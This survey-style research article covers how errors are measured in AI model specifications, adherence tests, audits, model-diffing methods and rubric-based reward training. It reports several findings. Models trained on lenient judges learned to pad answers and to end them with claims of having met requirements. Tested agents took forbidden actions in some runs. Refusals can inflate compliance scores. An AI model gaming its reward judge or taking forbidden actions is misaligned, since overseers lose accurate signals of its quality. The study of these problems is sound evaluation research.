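In software, researchers can measure both errors directly, because a specification can be a program that accepts or rejects a result. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models write such specifications in Python. In one problem, a function has to find two different elements in a list of numbers that add up to a target, and return their positions. If the list is 3, 2, 4 and the target is 6, the answer is positions 1 and 2, counting from zero. A specification that doesn't require two different positions would also accept position 0 twice, since 3 + 3 = 6. One that requires the smaller position to come first would reject "2, 1", although the problem allows either order.

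If we treat a specification like a prohibition, its picks are the results it rejects. Accepting position 0 twice is then a miss, and rejecting "2, 1" is a false positive. Chen and colleagues call a specification "complete" if it rejects every invalid test case (perfect recall on the tests) and "correct" if it accepts every valid one (perfect precision). Counting accepted results as the picks would swap recall and precision. A specification must be both complete and correct to pass.

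The benchmark has 2,494 self-contained problems and 500 real issues from large software projects. For the self-contained problems, the correct outputs came from a programming website's automatic judge, and the wrong outputs came from faulty programs written by other models. For the software projects, the repaired code represents valid behavior and the buggy code represents invalid behavior.

| Tasks | Model | Accepts all valid behavior | Rejects all invalid behavior | Both |
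|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained problems | GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Self-contained problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
| Software projects | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| Software projects | GPT-5 | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |

The specifications tended to be too loose on the self-contained problems, but in the software projects they were more often too strict or broken. GPT-5 rejected invalid behavior in software projects more reliably than any other model, yet fewer than a tenth of its specifications passed. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

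The results also depend on which cases the tests include. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), four models wrote specifications of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database in agreement. One specification lacked a limit on a number that incoming messages carry. Replaying recorded runs of the real system couldn't reveal this error, because no recorded run contained a message that the protocol forbids. A search through possible states found it, but replaying the recorded runs revealed mistakes in the voting rules that the search alone would have missed.

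### Where prose rules differ from code

A prose rule needs a judge, and judges interpret rules differently, whereas code returns the same verdict every time. Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 responses by OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that 48.1% of the responses violated the spec, while OpenAI's o3 judged that 35.5% did. Agreement among the three judges was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

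Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations rather than carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge accepted it because it contained no false statements. Another held that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. As with the label "between 2000 and 2003", the rule can be too broad or too narrow depending on how one reads it.

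Prose rules also have no equivalent of the programming website, which was an outside source of correct verdicts. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) notes that a checker can locate text with incompatible readings but can't determine whether the author left it open on purpose. The Model Spec deliberately leaves some text open. For actions with side effects, for example, it lists considerations to weigh instead of a mechanical rule.

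Some principles aren't meant to sort cases, and *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives the instruction "be helpful and honest and don't help make weapons" as an example. To classify harassment, the paper uses a document of over 300 lines in which every rule is meant to settle a boundary case. Such detail leaves judges less room to differ, but each added rule can be too broad or too narrow.

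### Testing one statement at a time

Most tests of adherence turn a specification's statements into prompts and have a model judge the answers. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models this way, with 20 prompts for each of 118 statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They were most interested in whether a model follows its developer's rules when the judge is a model from the same developer. The scores were 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

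The score for Google may reflect the document more than the models. It is based on rules from 2022 for a model called Sparrow, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether these rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt has a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote example responses, had people label them as compliant or noncompliant, and compared these labels with verdicts based on the rubrics. This is the same paired design as in CodeSpecBench, but it tests the rubrics rather than the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

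Adherence scores are calculated as if the specification were correct, so they measure the model's errors but not the specification's. A researcher who reads the results may still notice errors in the specification, but mostly rules that are too broad, because these make good answers fail and researchers usually read the failures. The problem with CPR was found this way. Rules that are too narrow are easier to miss because they let bad answers pass. Situations that no statement covers are never tested, because the prompts are based on the statements.

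Making a specification worse can raise a model's adherence score. If a model follows eight of ten rules, deleting the two it breaks raises its adherence from 80% to 100%. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to leave out difficult behaviors or describe them vaguely.

Some written statements also go untested. OpenAI organizes its prompts by codes that mark clauses in the Model Spec. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) counts 279 codes in the August 2026 version and another 126 statements that prescribe behavior but have no code. A test that follows the codes could skip almost a third of the statements, although prompts for neighboring clauses may cover some of them.

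Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, had three models select statements that an AI could follow or break in a single response or action. The models kept 68% of the statements from the OpenAI and Anthropic specifications, and a human expert agreed with 94.4% of those choices in a sample. After correcting for statements wrongly kept and wrongly rejected, the researchers estimate that 82% should have qualified. Recall was therefore about 78%, because the models found about 64 of every 82 suitable statements. This recall figure is rough because the expert checked only 60 statements across all types of document.

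Compliance scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Rhodes and Singer report that GPT-4o fails 70.7% of the strict rules that apply to it in the Model Spec, while OpenAI's test found 72% compliance. OpenAI's prompts are simple everyday requests about all kinds of rules, whereas Rhodes and Singer write four prompts per rule, including one that puts the model under adversarial pressure. The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. When the researchers switched between three judges, the models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

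Their compliance score also doesn't measure over-refusal, because it excludes prompts that the model declines. A model that follows a rule on three of four prompts and breaks it on the last scores 75%, but if it had declined the last prompt, it would have scored 100%. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* doesn't measure over-refusal either. All its scenarios involved something that the model makers' usage policies prohibit, so an agent that refused every task would have had a perfect score. The models it tested took forbidden actions in 2% to 79% of runs.

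A model may also pass a test on a document without reading it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test based on a constitution. One model answered 94.2% of a sample of the questions correctly without the constitution and 98.3% with it. The answers seem to follow from the text, but most of the questions can't reveal unclear wording in it, because the model can answer them without it.

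### Looking for situations outside the statements

To find gaps in a specification, researchers need test cases that don't come from its own statements. Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations. They had models write over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting saying, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model rated how strongly each answer favored each value. Widely spread ratings meant the models disagreed.

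The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed in 0.7% of low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% of high-disagreement ones. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer, which suggests a problem in the specification. For both figures, a failure meant that a majority of the three judges found fault. When one judge was enough, all five models failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios.

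These cases show both kinds of error. In some, the Model Spec included an instruction to assume good intentions but didn't list the particular risk among its restrictions, so the models had no clear basis for answering or refusing. In another, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items. All the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the judges passed every answer. If OpenAI wants its models to offer alternatives, the spec's wording fails to rule out a refusal without them.

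This method is better at finding over-refusal than dangerous gaps. The models that wrote the scenarios refused to produce many high-risk ones, so real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented. Xie and colleagues add that disagreement is an unreliable sign of a problem in the specification. Models can disagree because they were trained differently, even if the specification is clear. Disagreement also misses a contradiction if all the models happen to resolve it in the same way.

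Widespread use brings up situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case. It lists public feedback and problems found during development among its main reasons for updating the spec.

### Rules that contradict each other

Xie and colleagues looked for contradictions in the text itself. They define an inconsistency as a case where two rules of equal authority both apply and no response can satisfy both. For example, under one rule in the Model Spec, the model should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, and under another, it should help with creative writing without imposing an objective point of view. If a user asks for a fictional monologue in favor of slavery, the model breaks the first rule if it leaves out a condemnation and the second if it adds one.

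A contradiction like this always involves a rule that is too broad, because at least one of the two rules forbids whichever response the author prefers.

The researchers split the Model Spec into 405 rules and sorted them into 32 groups of related rules. A model then searched each group for contradictions. Each report had to include a concrete situation, an argument that no response would satisfy both rules, and an explanation of why the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. Two people reviewed each report. The table compares this method with two simpler ones. Precision here is the share of reported contradictions that the reviewers confirmed.

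| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Groups of rules, no argument required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Groups of rules, argument required | 13 | 5 | 38.5% |

Requiring an argument removed most false reports without reducing the number of confirmed ones. But the method's recall is unknown, because nobody knows how many contradictions the Model Spec contains. The search covered only pairs of rules within the same group, so it would miss a conflict that arises only when three rules apply together. It also can't find situations that no rule covers, since it starts from the rules.

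### Re-checking only the flagged transcripts

Audits with long conversations produce more text than people can read, so researchers often have a model flag suspicious transcripts and then review only those. One audit of Anthropic's constitution split the document into 205 testable statements and had a model act out difficult scenarios for each. A judge scored every transcript on 38 dimensions, and further models checked whether the transcripts with worrying scores contained genuine violations.

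Suppose such an audit covers 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a violation. The initial check flags 80 transcripts, including 35 of the 50 with violations. The review then dismisses 40 of the 45 false alarms and one real violation.

| Stage | Transcripts flagged | Real violations among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial check | 80 | 35 | 44% | 70% |
| After review | 39 | 34 | 87% | 68% |

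The review doubles precision but can't recover the 15 violations that the initial check missed. Recall after the review equals the initial check's recall multiplied by the share of flagged violations that the review keeps, so it can only stay the same or fall. Scoring more dimensions may raise recall, but only if the extra dimensions catch violations that the others miss.

The audit in this example would report a violation rate of 3.9%, although the true rate is 5%. Comparisons between models could still be fair if the audit missed the same share of each model's violations. But if a newer model's violations are subtler, its reported rate could fall just because the judge overlooks more of them.

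Finding out how much the initial check misses requires reading unflagged transcripts. The constitution audit included spot checks of some of these, but a small sample may not be enough. In the example, a random sample of 50 of the 920 unflagged transcripts would include at least one missed violation only a little more than half the time. A larger random sample would give an estimate of recall, which is also needed to correct the reported rate.

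### Describing how two models differ

When a developer changes a model, users may want a report listing how its behavior has changed. The report's precision is the share of listed differences that are real, and its recall is the share of real differences that are listed.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that controls false claims. The method sorts prompts into groups by topic and collects answers from the original and the changed model. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a description of a proposed difference between the two models. Another model then uses this description to score which of the two models each answer to a new prompt fits better, without being told which one wrote it. A proposed difference passes if these scores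 separate the two models better than chance.

Testing many proposals creates a risk of lucky passes. With 135 proposals and a 5% chance of error on each, about seven would pass even if the models were identical. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* proposals by their p-values, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank *k* for which

*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k* / *m*

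It accepts the proposals up to that rank. Under standard assumptions, no more than 5% of the accepted proposals are false on average.

One comparison involved a Llama model and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. On prompts about personality and values, an average of 108 of 135 proposals passed. With a 5% limit on false proposals, we would expect at most about five of those to be false. A proposal counts as false if it doesn't help tell the models apart, so the limit applies to each proposal as a whole rather than to its individual claims. For example, one accepted proposal states that the new model reasons step by step, emphasizes transparency and admits its limits as an AI, while the old one digresses and contradicts itself. The step-by-step reasoning alone might be enough to identify the new model, even if other parts of the description are wrong.

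An experiment with planted differences shows that accepted proposals can also be vague. Pope and colleagues gave a model one of 36 personas through its instructions and compared it with the same model without a persona. In every run, at least one accepted proposal identified the persona. Nearly all prompt groups produced an accepted proposal, but on average only 65% produced one that identified the persona. The other accepted proposals typically described related but less specific traits.

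The experiment's recall results are encouraging, but the planted personas were chosen to show up clearly in ordinary writing. Detecting smaller differences depends much more on the prompts. The researchers also examined a model that had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposals passed on prompts about personality and values, while an average of 10 out of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete factual texts. The proposals that passed described vaguer, less accurate answers. Someone who used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

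In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to assume that its user is a woman and compared it with the original on 1,000 real user prompts. One method had a language model compare the answers directly, and the other used SAE features. Both found real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers, but missed the assumption about gender entirely. The model hadn't expressed the assumption in any of its answers, so no method that reads only those answers could have found it.

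Using several methods can reveal some of the differences that a single method misses. In another comparison, a model trained on risky financial advice gave answers averaging 68 tokens, while the original model's averaged 496. Only the direct comparison reported this difference. But Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't detect differences that every method misses.

They also warn against judging a proposed difference by a single number. For each proposal, they measure how often the behavior appears in a pair of answers (frequency) and how often it points to the right model when it does appear (accuracy). Earlier work combined the two into the difference between how often each model shows the behavior. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 10 percentage points. So does one that appears in every pair but points to the right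 model only 55% of the time.

A description with a low frequency isn't necessarily too narrow. The proposal about harmful advice from the financial model had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%. A model has little opportunity to give harmful advice in response to most ordinary prompts, so the description may well cover nearly every case where it does.

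## Reward rubrics: what happens when coverage is rewarded

A reward rubric applies to a single prompt, unlike a specification. Developers train models on rubric scores, so a fault in a rubric can change how a model writes. The usual score is coverage, the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a response meets. Coverage measures recall, and models trained on it alone have learned to write much longer answers with more unnecessary and incorrect content.

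### How a rubric becomes a reward

A program can check the answers to many math and programming problems, and developers can use the result as a reward. Open-ended questions, including most medical ones, have no such check, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics instead. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about common mistakes, such as "The response avoids misinformation", 0.9.

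A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

coverage = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where *w*₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and *s*₁ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. If a rubric has two essential criteria and an optional one, a response that meets one essential criterion and the optional one earns 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

During training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely. A criterion therefore has an effect only if some of the 16 answers meet it and others don't.

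In the most successful variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up weights. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, which grades responses in medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, than a model trained on ratings given without a rubric. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, this result is mainly evidence of better coverage. A gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is more independent evidence that the training helped.

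Recall and precision can describe three different comparisons here, and a good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the others.

| Compared | Standard | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rubric's criteria | an expert's criteria | share of the expert's criteria that the rubric also has | share of the rubric's criteria that the expert also has |
| a judge's verdicts | a better judge's verdicts | share of the criteria actually met that the judge passes | share of the judge's passes that are right |
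| the response's content | the content the user needs | share of the needed content that the response contains | share of the response that is needed and correct |

Coverage approximates the recall of the response's content. It treats the rubric as a list of what the user needs and relies on the judge's verdicts, so errors in the criteria or the verdicts carry over into the reward.

### The rubric's criteria and an expert's

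Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small model to write rubrics from a prompt alone. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's rubrics. It was then trained on prompts with two responses, one of which was known to be preferred. A rubric earned a reward of 1 if it led a judge to score the preferred response higher, and 0 otherwise. Liu and Wang then compared the model's rubrics with expert ones on 542 other prompts.

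| Prompts | Measure | Before the second stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | recall | 31.1% | 27.4% |
| Chat | precision | 37.5% | 29.3% |
| Instruction following | recall | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| Instruction following | precision | 48.3% | 39.0% |

Both measures fell, but the rubrics identified the preferred response about as accurately as before. Their accuracy went from 52.7% to 52.3% on the chat prompts and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following.

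The reward helps explain this, because a tie between the two responses earned nothing and strict pass-or-fail rules often leave responses tied. The model therefore learned to write fewer such rules and more criteria that a judge scores from 0 to 100, many of them about general qualities such as accuracy. The criteria it dropped included explicit requirements of the prompt, such as writing the whole response in Spanish.

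Some of the fall may come from how criteria were matched. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. A criterion requiring an organized, coherent and easy-to-follow answer counted as a match. After the second stage, the model generated a criterion requiring an answer clear and organized enough to follow without specialized knowledge, which was not counted as a match.

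The loss of agreement also did little harm in practice. Liu and Wang used both versions of the rubric writer to train other models. With one training method, the average benchmark score was 57.9 with rubrics from before the second stage and 57.4 with rubrics from after it. With another method, the scores were 56.6 and 57.4, respectively.

We shouldn't expect even a very good rubric writer to reach 100% recall. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 write criteria for two attempts at the same task. When one set was treated as the standard for the other, recall was 0.43 and precision was 0.48. Some of the difference is intended, because the criteria partly concerned what happened in each attempt, and the estimate is based on only 24 pairs. It still suggests that Liu and Wang's recall of 31% is less poor than it looks.

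A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, reproduced fewer of GPT-5.4's criteria, with a recall of 0.21 and a precision of 0.39. When it merged criteria from several attempts into one rubric, it kept most of the criteria that GPT-5.4 kept, for a recall of 0.80, but its precision was 0.44 because it kept 15.3 criteria on average where GPT-5.4 kept 6.3. Many of the extra criteria were met by every attempt, so they don't make a good response fail, but they don't help tell responses apart.

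### The judge's verdicts

A correct criterion is of little use if the judge misapplies it. In one example from Liu and Wang, a user wants the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times, and two reward systems included this rule in their rubrics. One response had 16 p's and the other had 13. A judge that could run code counted the letters and preferred the response with 16 in all six runs, while a judge that only read the responses preferred the one with 13 every time.

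Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and counted each kind of error. The table covers responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Judge | Medical: wrongly passed | Medical: wrongly failed | Science: wrongly passed | Science: wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
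| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so a judge's precision and recall also depend on how many criteria the responses actually meet. If the responses meet 30% of the criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have a recall of 97% and a precision of only 44% on the medical prompts, compared with 77% and 69% for GPT-4o-mini and 89% and 85% for GPT-OSS-120B.

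These errors matter more in training because a model can learn to produce them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They counted a pass as wrong if all three stronger models rejected it.

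With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts. Two larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

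These shares cover only the new passes, not all the criteria the judge passed. Part of the rise could come from real improvements running out, which would make errors a larger share of the new passes. But HealthBench scores suggest that the model eventually got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, even though GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

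Both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrong passes, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the response implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related to, but different from, what the criterion required. Rubric writers could prevent some errors of the first kind by splitting a criterion with several parts into separate criteria.

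Models can also influence a judge more directly. Liu and Wang trained one model with a reward from a judge that only reads responses. On an instruction-following test, 56 of the model's 541 answers ended with an explicit claim to have met the requirements, compared with one before this training. Its average accuracy on the test fell from 77.0% to 73.8%.

Gandhi and colleagues are less worried about lenient judges. Qwen3.6-27B passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. They argue that leniency narrows the differences between rewards without changing how the responses rank. This is true if the judge is equally lenient toward every response. But if a judge wrongly passes a response that merely mentions a topic, it will rank that response above one that leaves the topic out, and the model will learn to merely mention topics.

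The three stronger models are also an imperfect standard. On medical criteria, they agreed with human experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did. Their agreement scores, each an average of F1 for passes and F1 for fails, were between 79.7 and 80.9, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. So when the stronger models reject a verdict by GPT-OSS-120B, either side could be wrong.

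### What the trained model writes

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. On 500 prompts, strong judges compared answers from the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B to answers from its base model. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the average ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

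| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other way. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the rubrics. Presence-based criteria require a response to include something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, while absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as incorrect medical statements. Language models had written these rubrics, in which presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria had 8.6%.

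Such an imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be misleading, repetitive or beside the point. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, but presence-based criteria still make up 76.1% of their weight.

After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%. It met 49.6% of the absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. The first change raised the reward by about 13 percentage points, while the second lowered it by only about 0.2. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing more about the subject. These rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

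Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. For the same prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the *share* of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), which suggests that errors increased mainly because the answers made more claims. The judges' instructions for rating factual correctness refer to the number of errors, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. This seems reasonable for medical advice, since each false claim could do harm.

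### Adding precision to the reward

Rewarding coverage can favor a padded answer. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Response A meets seven of them in 12 sentences, 11 of which are needed and correct. Response B meets eight in 40 sentences, 28 of which are needed and correct.

| Response | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 0.79 |
| B | 8/10 = 0.80 | 28/40 = 0.70 | 0.75 |

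Coverage scores B higher than A because it doesn't penalize B's 12 useless or incorrect sentences. F1 scores A higher. F-beta, which can weight recall more than precision, scores B higher once *β* is above about 1.4. If the additional criterion B meets is an urgent warning, B could well be the better answer.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a model on such a combined reward. A judge splits a response into sentences and decides which sentences help to meet which criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its sentences share equally, so the credit of sentence *i* is

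*c*ᵢ = *m*₁ᵢ/*K*₁ + *m*₂ᵢ/*K*₂ + …

Here *m*₁ᵢ is 1 if the sentence helps to meet criterion 1 and 0 if not, and *K*₁ is the number of sentences that help to meet it. (Criteria without any such sentence contribute nothing.) A sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each response. Then

precision = (number of sentences that are both necessary and correct) / (number of sentences)

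The reward is the F-beta score of this precision and the rubric coverage. If three sentences recommend the same drug and meet no other criterion, each gets a credit of 1/3. With a threshold of 0.5, none would count as necessary, not even the first. This measure of precision is strict, but it strongly discourages repetition.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

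| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 26.3% | – | 2,432 |
| coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| coverage, with more weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
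| preference over the base model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 31.3% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F1, with necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 36.9% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| F1, with necessity based on credit | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Training on coverage raised recall by 13 percentage points but cut precision by 21. The average F1 barely changed, although the answers became nearly four times as long and almost always lost to the base model's. This F1 is averaged over individual responses, so it can't be calculated from the recall and precision columns. The abstract compares the 68.0% win rate with 10.6%, which is the win rate of the version that added new criteria during training. The ordinary coverage reward had a win rate of 3.1%.

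One user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on coverage answered the question, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started again several times. It suggested the same three antihistamines in four places. A coverage reward doesn't penalize this repetition, and repeating may even raise the score if a later attempt meets a criterion that the first one missed.

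With the F1 reward, recall was only about 3 percentage points lower than with coverage, while precision was more than twice as high. Raising *β* to 1.25 brought recall to 35.8%, the same as with coverage, and precision was still 49.0%. Raising *β* to 2 reduced precision to 43.6% without improving recall. Rewarding the simple average of precision and recall raised precision to 55.3% but reduced recall to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

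The effects were smaller on science prompts. The coverage reward raised recall from 27.3% to 31.4% but lowered precision from 41.8% to 33.5%, and the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons with the base model. With the F-beta reward, recall was 30.4%, precision was 45.1%, and the win rate was 61.5%.

The combined reward also makes gaps in the rubric more harmful. A useful warning that the rubric's author forgot to include doesn't affect the coverage reward, but F-beta counts it as unnecessary and lowers precision, so training discourages it. Ryu and colleagues' results don't show an obvious problem, since the F1 model's safety rating was 6.06 out of 7, compared with 5.46 for the base model. But the risk should grow as rubrics get less complete.

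### Why general criteria helped so little

Ryu and colleagues tried to discourage padding by adding two criteria to every rubric. One required every part of the response to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%.

The problem seems to be how the criteria enter the reward, because the same two ideas worked much better in another form. In the "necessity judged directly" version, a judge decided whether each sentence was necessary and correct, and precision was the share of sentences that were both. This version's win rate was 44.0%.

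The difference probably has two causes. First, the added criteria are all-or-nothing, so cutting an answer's useless sentences from 20 to one earns no reward. If all the model's answers to a prompt fail a criterion, that criterion has no effect on training. Second, the added criteria have little weight. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed have about 26 criteria each, so two more of average weight would control only about 7% of the reward. With F1, by contrast, low precision lowers the whole score.

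Gunjal and colleagues found a different weakness when they trained a model only on general criteria, such as whether a response is concise and correct. That model did worse than models trained with rubrics for each prompt, because the general criteria didn't cover each prompt's requirements and common mistakes.

Gandhi and colleagues found that specific criteria can work even with a coverage reward, for an agent that carries out tasks in simulated apps. Their reward is (*p* − *f*) / (*p* + *f*), where *p* and *f* are the numbers of criteria that an attempt passes and fails. This equals 2 × coverage − 1, with all weights equal and irrelevant criteria left out. Their judge writes criteria after seeing the agent's attempts, and the researchers keep only those that at least one attempt failed. One criterion for a task about payment requests was "Approved all and only eligible requests", which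 covers both omissions and excesses.

After this training, the share of tasks that passed the benchmark's own tests rose from 69.4% to 85.3%, and the average length of an attempt fell from 18.7 turns to 14.7. Rewarding coverage therefore doesn't always lead to padding. The comparison with medical answers is loose, because an app task has a definite end state and unnecessary actions can spoil it, while a medical answer always has room for another fact.

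### How much depends on the judges

Most of the evidence on medical answers comes from language models, which wrote the rubrics, judged the criteria and compared the responses. In Ryu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 alone produced the recall, precision and win rates.

The judges' instructions may explain part of the preference for the base model. Mahmoud and colleagues told judges to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response, and Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions. This standard is sensible, but it works against the longer answers that coverage training produces.

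When Ryu and colleagues tried different instructions, the win rate of their F1 model rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. The win rate of another model, trained on precision criteria written in advance for each prompt, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The F1 model still did better than the base model, but a win rate that can change by 68 percentage points is weak evidence of quality on its own. They didn't report results with the new instructions for the models trained on coverage alone, so those models' very low win rates might also depend on the instructions.

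Necessity is also harder to judge than correctness. Ryu and colleagues compared their training judge with the majority vote of three stronger models on 40 responses. The correlation was 0.72 for whether a response meets a criterion and 0.70 for whether a sentence is correct, but only 0.53 for whether a sentence is necessary. The credit method is meant to help with this. When the researchers removed sentences from responses, starting with those the method marked as unnecessary, they could remove 40% with almost no loss of recall. But the rubric determines what counts toward recall, so this test can't show whether users would miss the sentences.

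Human experts checked the stronger judges' verdicts on individual criteria, but neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Ryu and colleagues report having people compare whole answers. The repeated allergy advice is clearly worse than a single good answer, whatever the judges' instructions. Patients and physicians might give completeness more weight than these judges do when an answer is longer but not repetitive.

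## Evaluation descriptions: whether a test measures what its name says

An evaluation has two descriptions. Its name describes the trait it measures, such as "reasoning" or "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear), and its instructions define which responses a judge should count as instances of that trait. A test named "sycophancy" might only cover users who show the model their poems, and its judge might flag every compliment, including deserved ones. These problems need separate fixes, because the first comes from the choice of situations and the second from how the judge labels responses.

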